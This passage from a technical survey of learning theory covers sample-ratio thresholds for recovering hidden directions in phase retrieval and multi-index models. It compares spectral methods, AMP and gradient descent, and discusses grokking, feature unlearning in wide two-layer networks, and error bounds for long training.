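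The agreement between predicted and simulated thresholds is good evidence for the conjecture, but not a proof. The theorem about the Hessian requires a loss with a continuous second derivative, but the Huber loss's second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at an error of 1. The long-time threshold also relies on the assumption that the DMFT process settles down.

### What the best efficient algorithms achieve

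A spectral method estimates the latent direction without training a network. It forms the matrix

D = (1/n) Σ_i T(y_i) x_i x_iᵀ

and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as its estimate of u. The preprocessing function T is free to choose. On average, D is a multiple of the identity plus E[T(y)(z² − 1)] u uᵀ, so T should give more weight to examples with large z². When n/d is constant, however, random fluctuations spread the eigenvalues of D into a wide bulk, and the signal has to be strong enough to push an eigenvalue out of it.

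Yue Lu and Gen Li proved exactly when this happens, and Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, build on their result. It is equivalent to the following test. Pick a number λ above the largest value of T and define f = T(y)/(λ − T(y)). Lower λ until E[f²] = 1/δ. The top eigenvector then has a non-vanishing overlap with u if

E[f · (z² − 1)] > 1/δ.

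For every choice of T, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the left side of this inequality by √(E[f²] · E[(z² − 1)²]). Since E[f²] = 1/δ and E[(z² − 1)²] = 2, this bound equals √(2/δ), which exceeds 1/δ only when δ > 1/2. If f and z² − 1 have normalised correlation c = E[f(z² − 1)]/√(2E[f²]), the threshold becomes 1/(2c²).

To reach 1/2, f must be proportional to z² − 1. In phase retrieval this is possible because the label is z² itself. Setting f = y − 1 and λ = 1 and solving for T gives

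T(y) = 1 − 1/y,

or, strictly, functions close to it, since T must stay below λ. No example gets a weight above 1, however large its label. Examples with labels near 0 get large negative weights. Their inputs are almost perpendicular to u, so they carry a lot of information about where u is not.

For a general single-index target whose direction is hard, the same calculation gives the algorithmic threshold

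δ_alg = 1 / E[(E[z² | y] − 1)²].

According to Montanari and Wang, Mondelli and Montanari (2019) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval* that a spectral method achieves weak recovery at every δ above this threshold.

Whether weak recovery is possible below δ_alg depends on the target. It is impossible in noiseless phase retrieval. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite the result that below a ratio of 1/2, no estimator beats a random guess in the limit, even with unlimited computing time. For other targets, the examples may contain enough information at ratios where all known efficient algorithms fail. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves weak recovery in that range, but have not proved it.

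The range can be infinite. Suppose the label is 1 if |z| lies between 0.5 and about 1.61, and 0 otherwise. The average of z² is 1 for both labels, so E[z² | y] − 1 is zero and δ_alg is infinite. On the order of d examples still determine u up to sign, because the label depends on z. Such targets are exceptional, since any change to either boundary makes δ_alg finite again.

### A limit on all first-order methods

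Celentano and colleagues proved a stronger negative result for first-order methods, a class that includes gradient descent with any loss and network covered so far. They derived a lower bound on the estimation error that any such method can reach after t steps, and showed that some first-order methods come arbitrarily close to it. The bound is a recursion, and for Gaussian latent directions it can be written in terms of q_t, the largest achievable squared overlap.

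After t steps, the best method knows part of each latent projection. Write z = √q_t G_0 + √(1 − q_t) G_1, where G_0 and G_1 are independent standard Gaussians, G_0 is the known part and G_1 the unknown part. The label then gives some information about G_1, and the next squared overlap is

q_{t+1} = S/(1 + S), with S = δ/(1 − q_t) · E[(E[G_1 | y, G_0])²].

Take the label |z|, which the theorem covers and which carries the same information as z². The label fixes z up to its sign, and G_0 makes one sign slightly more likely than the other. For small q_t, the conditional average of G_1 works out to about √q_t G_0 (z² − 1). Its mean square is 2q_t, so

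q_{t+1} ≈ 2δ q_t.

If q_0 = 0, the overlap stays at zero, which agrees with the earlier result that a constant number of gradient steps cannot find a hard direction. Suppose instead that the method receives a hint, meaning side information that has a small squared overlap q_0 with u. The hint adds about q_0 at every step. If δ is above 1/2, the overlap grows to a constant size however weak the hint is. If δ is below 1/2, the squared overlap levels off near q_0/(1 − 2δ), which goes to zero as q_0 does.

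An argument about eigenvalues and a quite different one about iterative algorithms thus give the same threshold of 1/2. They also agree for other labels, where the growth factor is δ/δ_alg. However, the theorem covers only a fixed number of steps, so it does not rule out success below δ_alg in a much longer run when the examples contain enough information about the target.

AMP with well-chosen functions attains the bound, which makes it a natural benchmark for gradient descent. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues report that AMP also recovers the latent direction perfectly in phase retrieval for δ above 1.13.

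### Why gradient descent needs more data

The Hessian of a single neuron has the same form as the matrix D, with weights −g_i in place of T(y_i). The minus sign appears because gradient descent follows the most negative eigenvalue, while the spectral method follows the largest. The weights g_i depend on pre-activations, which become dependent on the data during training, but Montanari and Wang show that the informative eigenvalues match those of a simpler matrix with weights Γ(y_i, ζ_i), where each ζ_i is random noise independent of the data. So gradient descent acts like a spectral method, except that the activation function, loss, step size and initial network weights determine its preprocessing.

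For a given target there is typically a single best preprocessing function, and Γ need not equal it. Noise also makes the preprocessing less effective. Two examples with the same label get different weights because their pre-activations differ, and this variation increases E[f²] without increasing the correlation with z² − 1. For gradient descent, unlike spectral methods, the informative eigenvalue must be negative as well as separate from the bulk, because a direction of positive curvature pulls the overlap back towards zero.

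All this raises the threshold from 1/2 to about 6 for GeLU, a factor of 12. Montanari and Wang argue that the thresholds at all steps stay strictly above the best spectral threshold except in special cases. Changing the loss or the activation function can reduce the gap, as the difference between GeLU and Quad shows.

#### Very small initial weights

Montanari and Wang describe a case in which the preprocessing has a simple formula. Suppose that σ(0) = σ′(0) = 0 and σ″(0) > 0, which holds for Quad but not for GeLU, and start from a weight vector of length d^(−C) for some large constant C. All pre-activations are then tiny, so σ′(v) is close to σ″(0)v, and the gradient coefficient of example i is about ℓ′(y_i, 0) σ″(0) ⟨w, x_i⟩. The update becomes

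w(t+1) ≈ (I + η σ″(0) D) w(t), with D = −(1/n) Σ_i ℓ′(y_i, 0) x_i x_iᵀ.

This is power iteration, a standard method for finding the top eigenvector of a matrix. Each step multiplies the component of w along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + ησ″(0)λ, so the component along the top eigenvector grows fastest. The weights start so small that the approximation holds for a number of steps proportional to log d. If C is large enough, those steps are enough to align w with the top eigenvector, even though its component in that direction starts at about 1/√d of its length.

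Gradient descent therefore carries out a spectral method with T(y) = −ℓ′(y, 0). For the Huber loss and the label y = z², T(y) = min(y, 1). Solving Lu and Li's condition numerically for this T gives a threshold of about 2.1.

| Label y | Best weight, 1 − 1/y | Weight from the Huber loss, min(y, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 1 |

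Both functions limit the influence of large labels, but the Huber loss makes almost no use of labels close to zero. It therefore loses the information in inputs nearly perpendicular to u and needs about four times as many examples as the best method. That still improves on the 3.6 predicted for the same neuron with starting weights of length 1. With the squared loss, T(y) would be y. The largest label among n examples grows with n, so a few examples would eventually dominate the matrix, and the method would fail at every fixed δ.

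The formula also suggests that gradient descent would reach the best spectral threshold if the loss had a derivative at zero that produces the best T. Montanari and Wang note that for a single latent direction, one can construct a loss and a gradient-based algorithm that succeed at every δ above δ_alg, essentially by imitating power iteration. The gap is therefore a property of standard losses and networks, not of gradient methods in general.

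#### Starting from a spectral estimate

A simpler remedy is to keep the network and the loss but change the starting point. In the same experiments with the GeLU neuron, Montanari and Wang started gradient descent from the best spectral estimate of u. The transition then came at a ratio about five times lower than from a random start, which puts it near 1.2. It is higher than 1/2 because the spectral estimate has only a small overlap just above that ratio, and a run counts as a success only if it ends with an overlap of at least 0.5.

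When gradient descent starts from a random point, it needs most of its examples to find the approximate direction. Improving a reasonable estimate of that direction takes far less data.

### Earlier predictions from physics

Physicists had already proposed that a change in the Hessian determines when gradient descent succeeds at phase retrieval. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied a neuron with σ(v) = v² and the squared loss, trained by gradient flow with the weight vector's length fixed. In their simulations, the training loss first fell to a plateau. They identified the points on this plateau with threshold states, where the lowest eigenvalue in the bulk of the Hessian is zero. Above some sample ratio, these states acquire a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards u, and the weights can escape.

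Calculating that ratio requires the joint distribution of the labels and pre-activations on the plateau. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues approximated it with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the theory of disordered materials, and obtained a threshold of 13.8. But in simulations with d up to 8,192, most runs succeeded before δ reached about 7. They could not explain the difference. In other runs with d = 16,384, some still failed at δ = 12, which suggested that the transition might depend on the dimension.

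Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, found an explanation by tracking the Hessian over time. They used the normalised loss (v² − y)²/(1 + y), which limits the effect of large labels. At a random start, the Hessian has an eigenvector that overlaps with u once δ exceeds 1.13. (AMP's threshold for perfect recovery has the same value but is a different quantity.) On the plateau, such an eigenvector exists only when δ exceeds 6.55, or 6.9 according to the replica method. For δ between 1.13 and the plateau threshold, the eigenvector exists at first and then disappears. At δ = 5.05, for instance, it is gone by time 3.

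The overlap starts at about 1/√d and grows exponentially while the useful eigenvector exists, so it needs a time of order log d to reach a constant size. In the limit of infinite d, the eigenvector disappears before then. At any realistic d, log d is small enough for the weights to gain a substantial overlap before the eigenvector disappears. In one run with d = 2048 and δ = 3.1, the overlap had reached about 0.4 by the time the loss was on its plateau, and the network then found u exactly. The effect fades very slowly as d grows, since doubling log d from its value at d = 2048 would require a d of about 4 million.

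To test this explanation, Bonnaire and colleagues removed the early advantage by keeping the weights exactly perpendicular to u for 60,000 steps before letting them move freely. The transition moved up to about 5.5 and no longer shifted with d. This supports the explanation, although 5.5 is still below the predicted 6.55, a difference they leave to future work. To use the early advantage fully, they also started gradient descent from the lowest eigenvector of the initial Hessian. It then recovered u almost perfectly above a ratio of about 2.14, but got stuck at a partial overlap with u between 1.13 and 2.14.

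The table below compares these predictions with those for the Huber loss. The first three columns of numbers give the sample ratio above which the Hessian has an informative eigenvector. For the Huber loss, this eigenvector must also have a negative eigenvalue.

| Activation and loss | Random start | After 10 steps | Long-time limit | Simulated transition from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
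| GeLU, Huber | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 | about 6 |
| Quad, Huber | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | about 3.6 |
| v², normalised | 1.13 | not given | 6.55 | well below 6.55 |
| v², squared | not given | not given | 13.8 | mostly below 7 |

Each loss and activation function has its own long-time threshold, so the rows of the table do not estimate the same quantity. In every case where researchers have tracked the threshold over time, training raises it. The rise is largest for the normalised loss, where the simulations also deviate most clearly from the limit. For GeLU, the threshold starts close to its final value, which leaves less room for early successes.

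The two approaches also rest on different assumptions. The physics calculations assume that gradient descent ends up in threshold states, which they describe approximately. Montanari and Wang consider the resulting picture correct but note that this kind of analysis is generally not exact, even in the limit. Their own calculation follows gradient descent from its actual starting point and needs no assumption about where it gets stuck, but they can carry it out for only a few dozen steps.

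Some proofs also show that gradient descent succeeds from a random start, but they give only the order of magnitude of the number of examples needed. For the squared loss, the best guarantee that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite requires d times a power of log d examples. They took their finite threshold as a sign that the logarithms are unnecessary. Bonnaire and colleagues cite work that removes the logarithms by changing the loss. With order d examples, every minimum of the modified loss is global, so methods such as gradient descent can find u from any start.

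### Several latent directions

The benchmark is less certain when there is more than one latent direction. According to Montanari and Wang, Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits of Weak Learnability in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models*, analysed AMP with a hint about the latent directions for certain classes of link functions. As the hint becomes weaker, a sharp threshold δ_alg remains, as in the single-direction recursion above. Montanari and Wang also say that no one has proved that this threshold describes what happens without a hint.

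*Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models* (Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) and *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models* (Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli, 2025) present optimal spectral methods for this case. Montanari and Wang write that these methods achieve weak recovery above δ_alg, but in a footnote they call it an open problem whether any spectral algorithm matches δ_alg when k > 1, so their account leaves the exact status of the result unclear. They also state that neither paper provides evidence that the problem is hard below the threshold.

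*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) answers the coarser question of how the number of examples must scale with d. The answer depends on the generative exponent, which for a single latent direction is the smallest order j for which some function of the label is correlated with the Hermite polynomial He_j(z). Unlike the information exponent, it allows any transformation of the label. It is 1 for He_3, whose direction is easy; 2 for phase retrieval; and 4 for the example in which the label records whether |z| lies between 0.5 and 1.61. For typical targets with several directions, the exponent is at most 2, and a sequence of spectral steps then finds all the latent directions, including the hard ones, from order d examples, though the result does not give the constant in front of d.

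Neural networks come close to the same scaling. Montanari and Wang cite a proof by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) that networks trained one layer at a time learn a broad class of such targets from order d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The open question is therefore the size of the constant for ordinary gradient descent. When some directions are easy, the network learns them in the first few steps, and the weights in its Hessian can then depend on the projections onto those directions as well as on the label. The projections provide more information for finding the hard directions, but the activation function and the loss still determine how the network uses it. Montanari and Wang's formulas for δ_NN cover this case for very wide networks, but they compute numerical thresholds only for phase retrieval, so the size of the gap for a target such as s(z_1) + s(z_2) is unknown.

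## Does a network learn the features before or after it fits the noise?

The order depends on the network and the target. In exact descriptions of training, a single neuron learning a hard direction fits its training sample first and finds the direction much later, while a wide network learning an easy direction finds it first and fits the noise only after a time that grows with the width.

### One neuron and a hard direction

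Montanari and Wang trained one GeLU neuron on 87,500 phase retrieval examples, with d = 5,000 and δ = 17.5. At first the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its starting value and the overlap near zero. Around step 80 the neuron turned towards the latent direction, and the gap between the two losses closed. Both losses then levelled off near 0.6. They could not reach zero because a GeLU neuron's output is close to zero for negative pre-activations, while the label z² is large for both large positive and large negative z.

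Grokking is a drop in test error that comes well after the training error has fallen. Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for small networks trained on tables of arithmetic operations.

In a second set of runs, Montanari and Wang kept d = 5,000, set the step size to 0.5 and varied the sample ratio.

| δ | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | The overlap stays near zero |
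| 10 | 50,000 | The neuron learns the direction near step 300 |
| 15 | 75,000 | The neuron learns the direction near step 100 |
| 50 | 250,000 | The neuron learns quickly, with almost no generalisation gap |

These results fit the predicted threshold of about 6, but they test it only loosely. The threshold depends on the step size, and Montanari and Wang calculated it for a step size of 1.5, while these runs used a smaller one. The runs show only that the transition for the smaller step size is between 5 and 10.

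In its first few steps, the network can only fit the sample. Above the threshold, the small initial overlap then grows along a Hessian eigenvector whose eigenvalue is negative.

A rough calculation shows how slow this growth is. With d = 5,000 the overlap starts at about 0.014, so it has to grow 35-fold to reach 0.5. Growth of 1.2% per step takes 300 steps, and growth of 3.6% takes 100. If g is the distance of the informative eigenvalue below zero, or below the edge of the bulk where that edge is negative, each step multiplies the overlap by about 1 + ηg. The number of steps needed is then about

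log(√d) / (ηg).

Because g is zero at the threshold, the delay grows without limit as δ decreases toward it. This also affects measurements of the threshold. In the experiments that located the transition, Montanari and Wang stopped every run after at most 1,000 steps, so a neuron whose overlap grew by much less than 0.4% per step counted as a failure even if it would have succeeded later.

More data shortens the delay but also shrinks the gap that makes it visible. The memory term in the DMFT equations has a factor of 1/δ, which is five times smaller at δ = 50 than at δ = 10. Grokking is therefore easiest to see at moderate ratios above the threshold. Closer to the threshold, the drop may come too late to observe, and far above it the network hardly overfits.

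Montanari and Wang saw the same two stages with the Quad activation at δ = 10 and with ReLU at δ = 17.5, though their theorems do not cover the ReLU run.

### A wide network and an easy direction

Montanari and Urbani studied a network in which both layers learn. The first-layer weight vectors always have length 1, and all m output weights start at the same value a_0. The label is y = φ(z) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, where z is the projection of the input onto a single latent direction u. The average of φ(z)z is not zero, so u is an easy direction. They trained the network by gradient flow on the squared loss, with time scaled so that each neuron's speed does not depend on the width.

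The number of examples is n = αmd, with α fixed. The first layer has md weights, so α is the number of examples per weight, and it is 0.3 in most of their calculations. The ratio δ used elsewhere in this report equals αm, so it grows with the width m.

Solving the general DMFT equations is too costly for very wide networks, so Montanari and Urbani made an approximation. The network's error on one example is a random function of the weights, and they replaced it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Two functions of one variable determine this covariance:

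K(q) = E[σ(G)σ(G′)] and S(q) = E[σ(G)φ(G′)],

where G and G′ are standard Gaussians with correlation q. (The paper uses other letters.) The averages over random paths of the pre-activations then become explicit formulas. Because all neurons start alike, they also share the same overlap and the same output weight, so the number of equations does not grow with m. Montanari (2025), in *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows solutions for widths up to 16,384.

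When m goes to infinity at a fixed time, the memory terms disappear, and two ordinary differential equations remain. One is for the inner product v of each neuron with u, and the other for the output weight a:

dv/dt = αa(1 − v²)[S′(v) − a v K′(v²)],

da/dt = α[S(v) − a K(v²)].

In the first equation, S′(v) pulls each neuron towards u. The term a v K′(v²) opposes this pull, because the other neurons already account for part of the label. The factor 1 − v² keeps the weight vector at length 1. The training and test errors are equal in this limit:

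error = ½[τ² + E[φ(z)²] − 2a S(v) + a² K(v²)].

In these equations, the kind of direction affects whether learning can start from v = 0, where the rate of change of v is αa S′(0). For an easy direction with a suitable activation function, this rate is positive and learning begins at once. In phase retrieval, S(v) is proportional to v², so S′(0) = 0 and v stays at zero.

One of the paper's examples uses τ = 0.3, α = 0.3 and K(q) = S(q) = 0.9q + q³/6, which corresponds to a target of the same form as a neuron. In a numerical solution of the two equations from a_0 = 1, the overlap reaches 0.5 before time 3. By time 7 the error has fallen from 0.58 to about 0.06, close to the minimum of 0.045 set by the label noise, but the overlap is only about 0.75. A wide network can predict well with partly aligned neurons because their components in other directions average out.

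The memory terms disappear because there are many examples per dimension (large n/d), so they also disappear in networks that are not wide. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) shows that for single-index models with large n/d, the weights stay close to a deterministic path described by two numbers per step.

### Why the noise comes later

A network can fit noise only if its outputs can vary enough from one example to the next. Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 that, for networks of this kind, the generalisation gap is at most a constant times

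(average size of the output weights) × √(d/n).

With n = αmd, the second factor is 1/√(αm), or 0.018 for m = 10,000 and α = 0.3. So as long as the output weights are of order one, a wide network cannot overfit much, whatever its first-layer weights are. The output weights have to grow to order √m for the network to fit the noise.

They do grow, but slowly. Montanari and Urbani calculated the first correction to the large-width equations and found that it adds about a_∗t/m to the output weight at large times t, for some positive constant a_∗. The correction becomes important when t is of order m. The paper divides training into three periods:

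- **Times of order 1.** The network learns the latent direction, and the training and test errors fall together.
- **Times between 1 and m.** The output weights grow and the training error falls slowly. The test error stays roughly constant.
- **Times of order m and beyond.** The output weights reach order √m, the training error goes to zero and the test error rises.

In the last period the network also loses the feature. The overlap falls to order 1/√m, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The network still keeps the part of the target that is linear in z, because a is of order √m and v is of order 1/√m, so their product av is of order one. The contributions of quadratic and cubic terms are proportional to av² and av³, and both vanish as m grows. In the example above, the best linear predictor has an error of 0.128, nearly three times the unavoidable error, and the noise that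 the network has fitted adds to this.

Montanari and Urbani describe the output weights as a slow variable. At each moment, the rest of the network settles to roughly the state it would reach if the output weights stayed at their current size. They tested this by plotting the errors against a/√m instead of time. As the width increased, the curves approached the one for networks whose output weights never change. Whether the two agree exactly in the limit is an open problem.

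### Starting with large output weights

The network learns the features before it fits the noise only if the output weights start small. If a_0 = γ_0√m, the network is in the lazy regime. By a time of order 1/m, it has learned the best linear approximation to the target, and the first-layer weights have moved by only about 1/√m.

At times of order 1, the first-layer weights move a long way, but perpendicular to u. The training error falls while the test error stays the same, so large movement of these weights isn't evidence of feature learning. If γ_0 is above a certain threshold, the training error reaches zero in this period. Otherwise it stalls at a positive value until the output weights have grown enough, which again takes a time of order m. The network doesn't learn the nonlinear part of the target at any point.

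Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, also found that the first layer changes quickly and the second slowly, in an infinitely wide network trained with large-batch stochastic gradients. In their analysis, unlearning is not inevitable, since a strong leading nonlinear term in the target promotes it and the initial scale of the output weights can mitigate it. This need not conflict with the harm that large output weights do in the lazy regime, because the two papers take different limits. But the scale of the output weights can affect the learning of a feature and its later unlearning in different ways.

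### How strong is the evidence?

Montanari and Urbani compared their solutions with stochastic gradient descent on actual networks. In the first test, the labels were pure noise. The output weights stayed nearly constant until a time that increased with the width, and the training error then fell rapidly to zero. When they plotted a/√m against t/m, the results for different widths lay approximately on one curve, as expected if the slow time scale is proportional to m.

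The second test used a single-index target with d = 200 and α = 0.3. Montanari's slides show widths from 32 to 512, so the number of examples ran from about 1,900 to 31,000. Some of these networks were wider than the input dimension, although the theory takes d to infinity before m. The simulations are good evidence that the qualitative results don't depend on the Gaussian approximation or on using gradient flow instead of stochastic gradient descent. They are weaker evidence about exact exponents, and Montanari and Urbani say that even their numerical solutions could not determine how the onset of overfitting scales with m when there is a latent direction.

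The proofs cover less. Celentano and colleagues had already proved the DMFT equations for the original network at a fixed width and over a fixed time. The equations for the Gaussian approximation come from a heuristic derivation, and so does the analysis of times that grow with m. Montanari and Urbani did, however, prove two statements about the original network with small initial output weights:

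1. For a bounded activation function with bounded slope, the generalisation gap at time t is at most a constant times (a_0 + a_1t)²/√m, where a_1 does not depend on m. The gap therefore stays small for times much shorter than m^(1/4).
2. Under slightly stronger conditions, the two-equation description is accurate up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3).

Together these are enough to prove the order of events for wide networks in some cases. For large enough m, (log m)^(1/3) exceeds any fixed time, so if the error in the two equations gets close to the unavoidable level, a wide enough network gets there before it overfits. However, the proofs do not show that the network then goes on to overfit or unlearn. They also leave a large range of times uncovered. For m = 10,000, m^(1/4) is 10, while the predicted time scale for overfitting is 10,000.

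### What decides the order

The table compares the cases. For the single neuron, δ is moderately above the threshold.

| | One neuron, hard direction | Wide network, easy direction, small output weights | Wide network, easy direction, large output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the direction | after about log d steps | at times of order 1 | learns only the linear part of the target |
| Generalisation gap opens | within a few steps | at times of order m | at times of order 1 |
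| Test error | flat, then falls | falls, stays low, then rises | falls early, then stays flat or rises |
| Best time to stop | after the late fall | before times of order m | after the early fall |

The single neuron and the wide network differ in several ways, so the comparison alone does not show which difference matters. The equations help separate their effects. The time needed to learn a direction depends on its kind. The sample ratio determines the size of the early gap and, for a hard direction, whether learning happens at all. Width and the scale of the output weights determine how much noise the network can fit, and when.

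Changing one factor at a time gives intermediate cases. A narrow network with an easy direction learns and overfits together, as the linear neuron in the earlier worked example did in its first step. For a wide network with a hard direction, the learning time should grow like log d and the overfitting time like m. If both estimates hold, the network still learns the feature before it overfits whenever m is much larger than log d. No one has worked this case out. Montanari and Urbani note that general targets with two or more latent directions require times of order log d, and they expect the same qualitative behavior.

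It is less clear whether extra neurons by themselves delay overfitting. At fixed α, doubling the width also doubles the number of examples, and Bartlett's bound depends on n/d but not directly on the width. In the abstract of their conference paper, Montanari and Urbani state that the time scales separate when the width and n/d are both large. A summary from Urbani's institute, IPhT's *A scenario for learning in overparametrized neural networks* (2025), goes further and suggests that the mechanism explains why huge networks work. The calculations support this for networks whose data grow with their size, but not for ever larger networks trained on the same data.

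Early stopping helps the wide network but can hurt the single neuron. In the wide network, it preserves the feature and avoids fitting the noise, and Montanari and Urbani place the best stopping time at the end of the first period. A common rule is to stop once the test error has failed to improve for, say, 100 steps. For the single neuron at δ = 10, this rule would probably end training long before step 300, and the neuron would never find the direction. The test error can be flat because the network has finished learning or because it is still escaping from a saddle. The lowest eigenvalues of the Hessian could help distinguish these cases, although a negative eigenvalue alone does not prove that a useful direction remains.

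### How far does this explain grokking?

Montanari and Wang give a quantitative account of one way grokking can happen. Their experiments on it use a single neuron, Gaussian inputs and noiseless phase retrieval. The account relies on the conjecture that the Hessian determines when the neuron learns.

Unlike the single neuron, the networks in the original grokking experiments fitted their training examples almost perfectly long before they generalised. The neuron has 5,000 weights and tens of thousands of examples, so it can fit them only slightly, and its training loss stays well above zero. The mechanism depends on this remaining error, because with a convex loss the Hessian's negative eigenvalues disappear once the predictions match the labels. Any later improvement in a network that fits every example must therefore have another cause, such as weight decay slowly moving the network from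 one perfect fit to another.

The opposite order, in which useful structure comes before memorisation, also appears in much larger models. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al., 2025) studies diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The models began to produce good samples at a training time that did not depend on the number of training examples, and began to reproduce training images at a later time that grew in proportion to that number. The evidence comes from experiments with a standard image architecture and from a solvable model with random features. The solvable model's features are fixed, so feature learning cannot explain the gap between the two times. The similarity to the wide two-layer network therefore does not show that the mechanism is the same.

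## Can the analysis follow training beyond a constant number of steps?

The DMFT and Hessian theorems fix the number of steps t and then let d go to infinity. But a randomly initialized network needs about log d steps to learn a hard direction, so these theorems only cover the period before that learning begins. Proofs now cover the whole process for AMP on phase retrieval, and for some forms of gradient descent when n/d grows like a power of log d. The problem is still open for ordinary gradient descent at a constant ratio n/d.

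### Why the escape takes about log d steps

Suppose each gradient step multiplies the overlap with a hard direction by 1.1. Starting from about 1/√d, the overlap then grows as follows.

| Dimension d | Starting overlap | Overlap after 41 steps | Steps to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 41 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.05 | 65 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 89 |

A hundredfold increase in d adds only about 24 steps. But if we fix the number of steps at 41 and let d grow, the overlap goes to zero.

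The DMFT equations don't capture this growth because they start from an overlap of exactly zero. Montanari and Wang point out that the weights deviate from the DMFT prediction by order 1/√d. The starting overlap is one of these deviations, so an analysis of the escape has to track a quantity no larger than the error of the usual approximation.

### How errors accumulate

Errors can also grow from step to step. Suppose each step adds a new error of size 1/√d and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After t steps the total error is at most

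(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)) / √d.

If L is below 1, the error bound stays of order 1/√d however long training lasts. If L = 1, the bound is t/√d, which is still negligible after log d steps. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. Suppose the overlap grows by a factor of g at each step. When the overlap reaches a constant size, the error bound is small for large d only if L is less than g. With g = 1.1, L = 2 and d = 10,000, the bound passes 0.5 after six steps, while the overlap takes about 41 steps to reach the same size.

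Early proofs of state evolution gave no error bounds for finite n. Rush and Venkataramanan (2016), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Approximate Message Passing Algorithms*, supplied them for AMP in linear regression with Gaussian data. They bounded the probability that an average over coordinates, such as the squared error, differs from its predicted value by more than ε. The bound is

K_t exp(−κ_t n ε²), with K_t = C^(2t) (t!)^10 and κ_t = 1/(c^(2t) (t!)^22),

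where C and c are constants. For fixed t, this probability falls exponentially in n. But because of the factorials, the bound is useful only while t is smaller than order log n / log log n, which is slightly too short for an escape.

The constants are also very pessimistic. For t = 5, (t!)^22 is about 5 × 10^45, so the bound gives no information at any realistic n. In simulations, however, several hundred measurements are already enough for good agreement with state evolution. Rush and Venkataramanan believe that any proof by induction over the steps will produce factorials of this kind. They leave open whether a different proof could allow more steps.

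In *Dimension-Free Bounds for Generalized First-Order Methods via Gaussian Coupling*, Reeves (2025) avoids the induction and treats gradient descent directly. He compares the algorithm with a simpler process, in which each iterate is a known function of the earlier ones plus Gaussian noise of known covariance. He constructs both from the same random matrix and uses a second, independent matrix to replace the randomness that earlier steps have revealed. This construction, called a coupling, lets him bound the distance between the two processes in a single comparison.

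If we multiply the weights by √d, so that each entry is of order one, the whole weight vector has length about √d. For a fixed number of steps and Lipschitz functions, Reeves proves that its distance from the simpler process stays bounded as d grows. The bound contains the factor

(1 + 4L_f + L_g)^(T−1),

where T is the number of steps, L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the functions that the matrix multiplies, and L_g is that of the remaining terms. It therefore remains useful for a small multiple of log d steps. How small depends on the constants. If L_f = L_g = 1, the factor is 6^(T−1), which exceeds √d at T = 4 for d = 10,000 and at T = 7 for d = 100 million.

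The bound also gets worse when successive iterates are nearly parallel, because their covariance matrix is then close to singular. This is likely to happen on a plateau, where gradient descent spends most of its time before it finds a hard direction.

Reeves shows with an example that exponential growth of the error is sometimes unavoidable. Each iterate in the example is λ times the previous one plus the product of a symmetric Gaussian matrix with a fixed vector. The variance of this product is twice as large along the fixed vector as in other directions, whereas state evolution assumes noise with equal variance in all directions. The discrepancy has size √2 − 1, about 0.41, and every later step multiplies it by λ. When λ is above 1, the error therefore grows exponentially under any coupling. However, the iterates grow at the same rate, so the error relative to their length does not increase.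 The example rules out a better bound that holds for all first-order methods, but the error could still grow more slowly for gradient descent with weights of stable length.

### Proofs that use slightly more data

The escape is easier to follow when n/d grows with d. In 2019, Yuxin Chen, Yuejie Chi, Jianqing Fan and Cong Ma proved that gradient descent from a random start solves phase retrieval with Gaussian inputs once n/d exceeds a power of log d. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* describes how the weights move in this case. Take one neuron with σ(v) = v² and half the squared error as the loss. Let α be the component of its weight vector along u, and β the length of the rest. With unlimited data,

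α(t+1) = [1 − 6η(α(t)² + β(t)² − 1)] α(t),

β(t+1) = [1 − 6η(α(t)² + β(t)² − 1/3)] β(t).

At the start, α is about 1/√d and β is about 1. The first bracket is then close to 1, so α hardly changes, while β shrinks to about 1/√3 within a few steps. This raises the first bracket to about 1 + 4η, and α grows exponentially until it is of order one. After that, α approaches 1 and β goes to zero. For η = 0.1 and a starting overlap of exactly 1/√d, the overlap passes 0.5 after 12 steps when d = 10,000 and after about 25 when d = 100 million.

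Training on a finite sample stays close to this path if no example has much influence on the weights. One can prove this by comparing the training run with a second run that omits one example. The omitted example is independent of the second run's weights, so its pre-activation there behaves like that of a new input. If the two runs stay close, its pre-activation in the original run behaves in nearly the same way. This works when n/d grows, because an example's direct contribution to its own pre-activation is of order d/n and so vanishes. When n/d stays constant, the contribution doesn't vanish, and the weights do not concentrate around any deterministic path.

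*Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* extends this approach to other single-index models. In general, its error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps and covers only a small multiple of log d steps. Covering more requires further assumptions, because gradient descent on a non-convex loss may diverge soon afterwards. If gradient descent on the test error eventually converges at a geometric rate, each step in that phase shrinks the earlier errors, and under further conditions the bound holds for as many as n^100 steps. The analysis can then follow the long final phase of training, but the search before it remains difficult to analyse.

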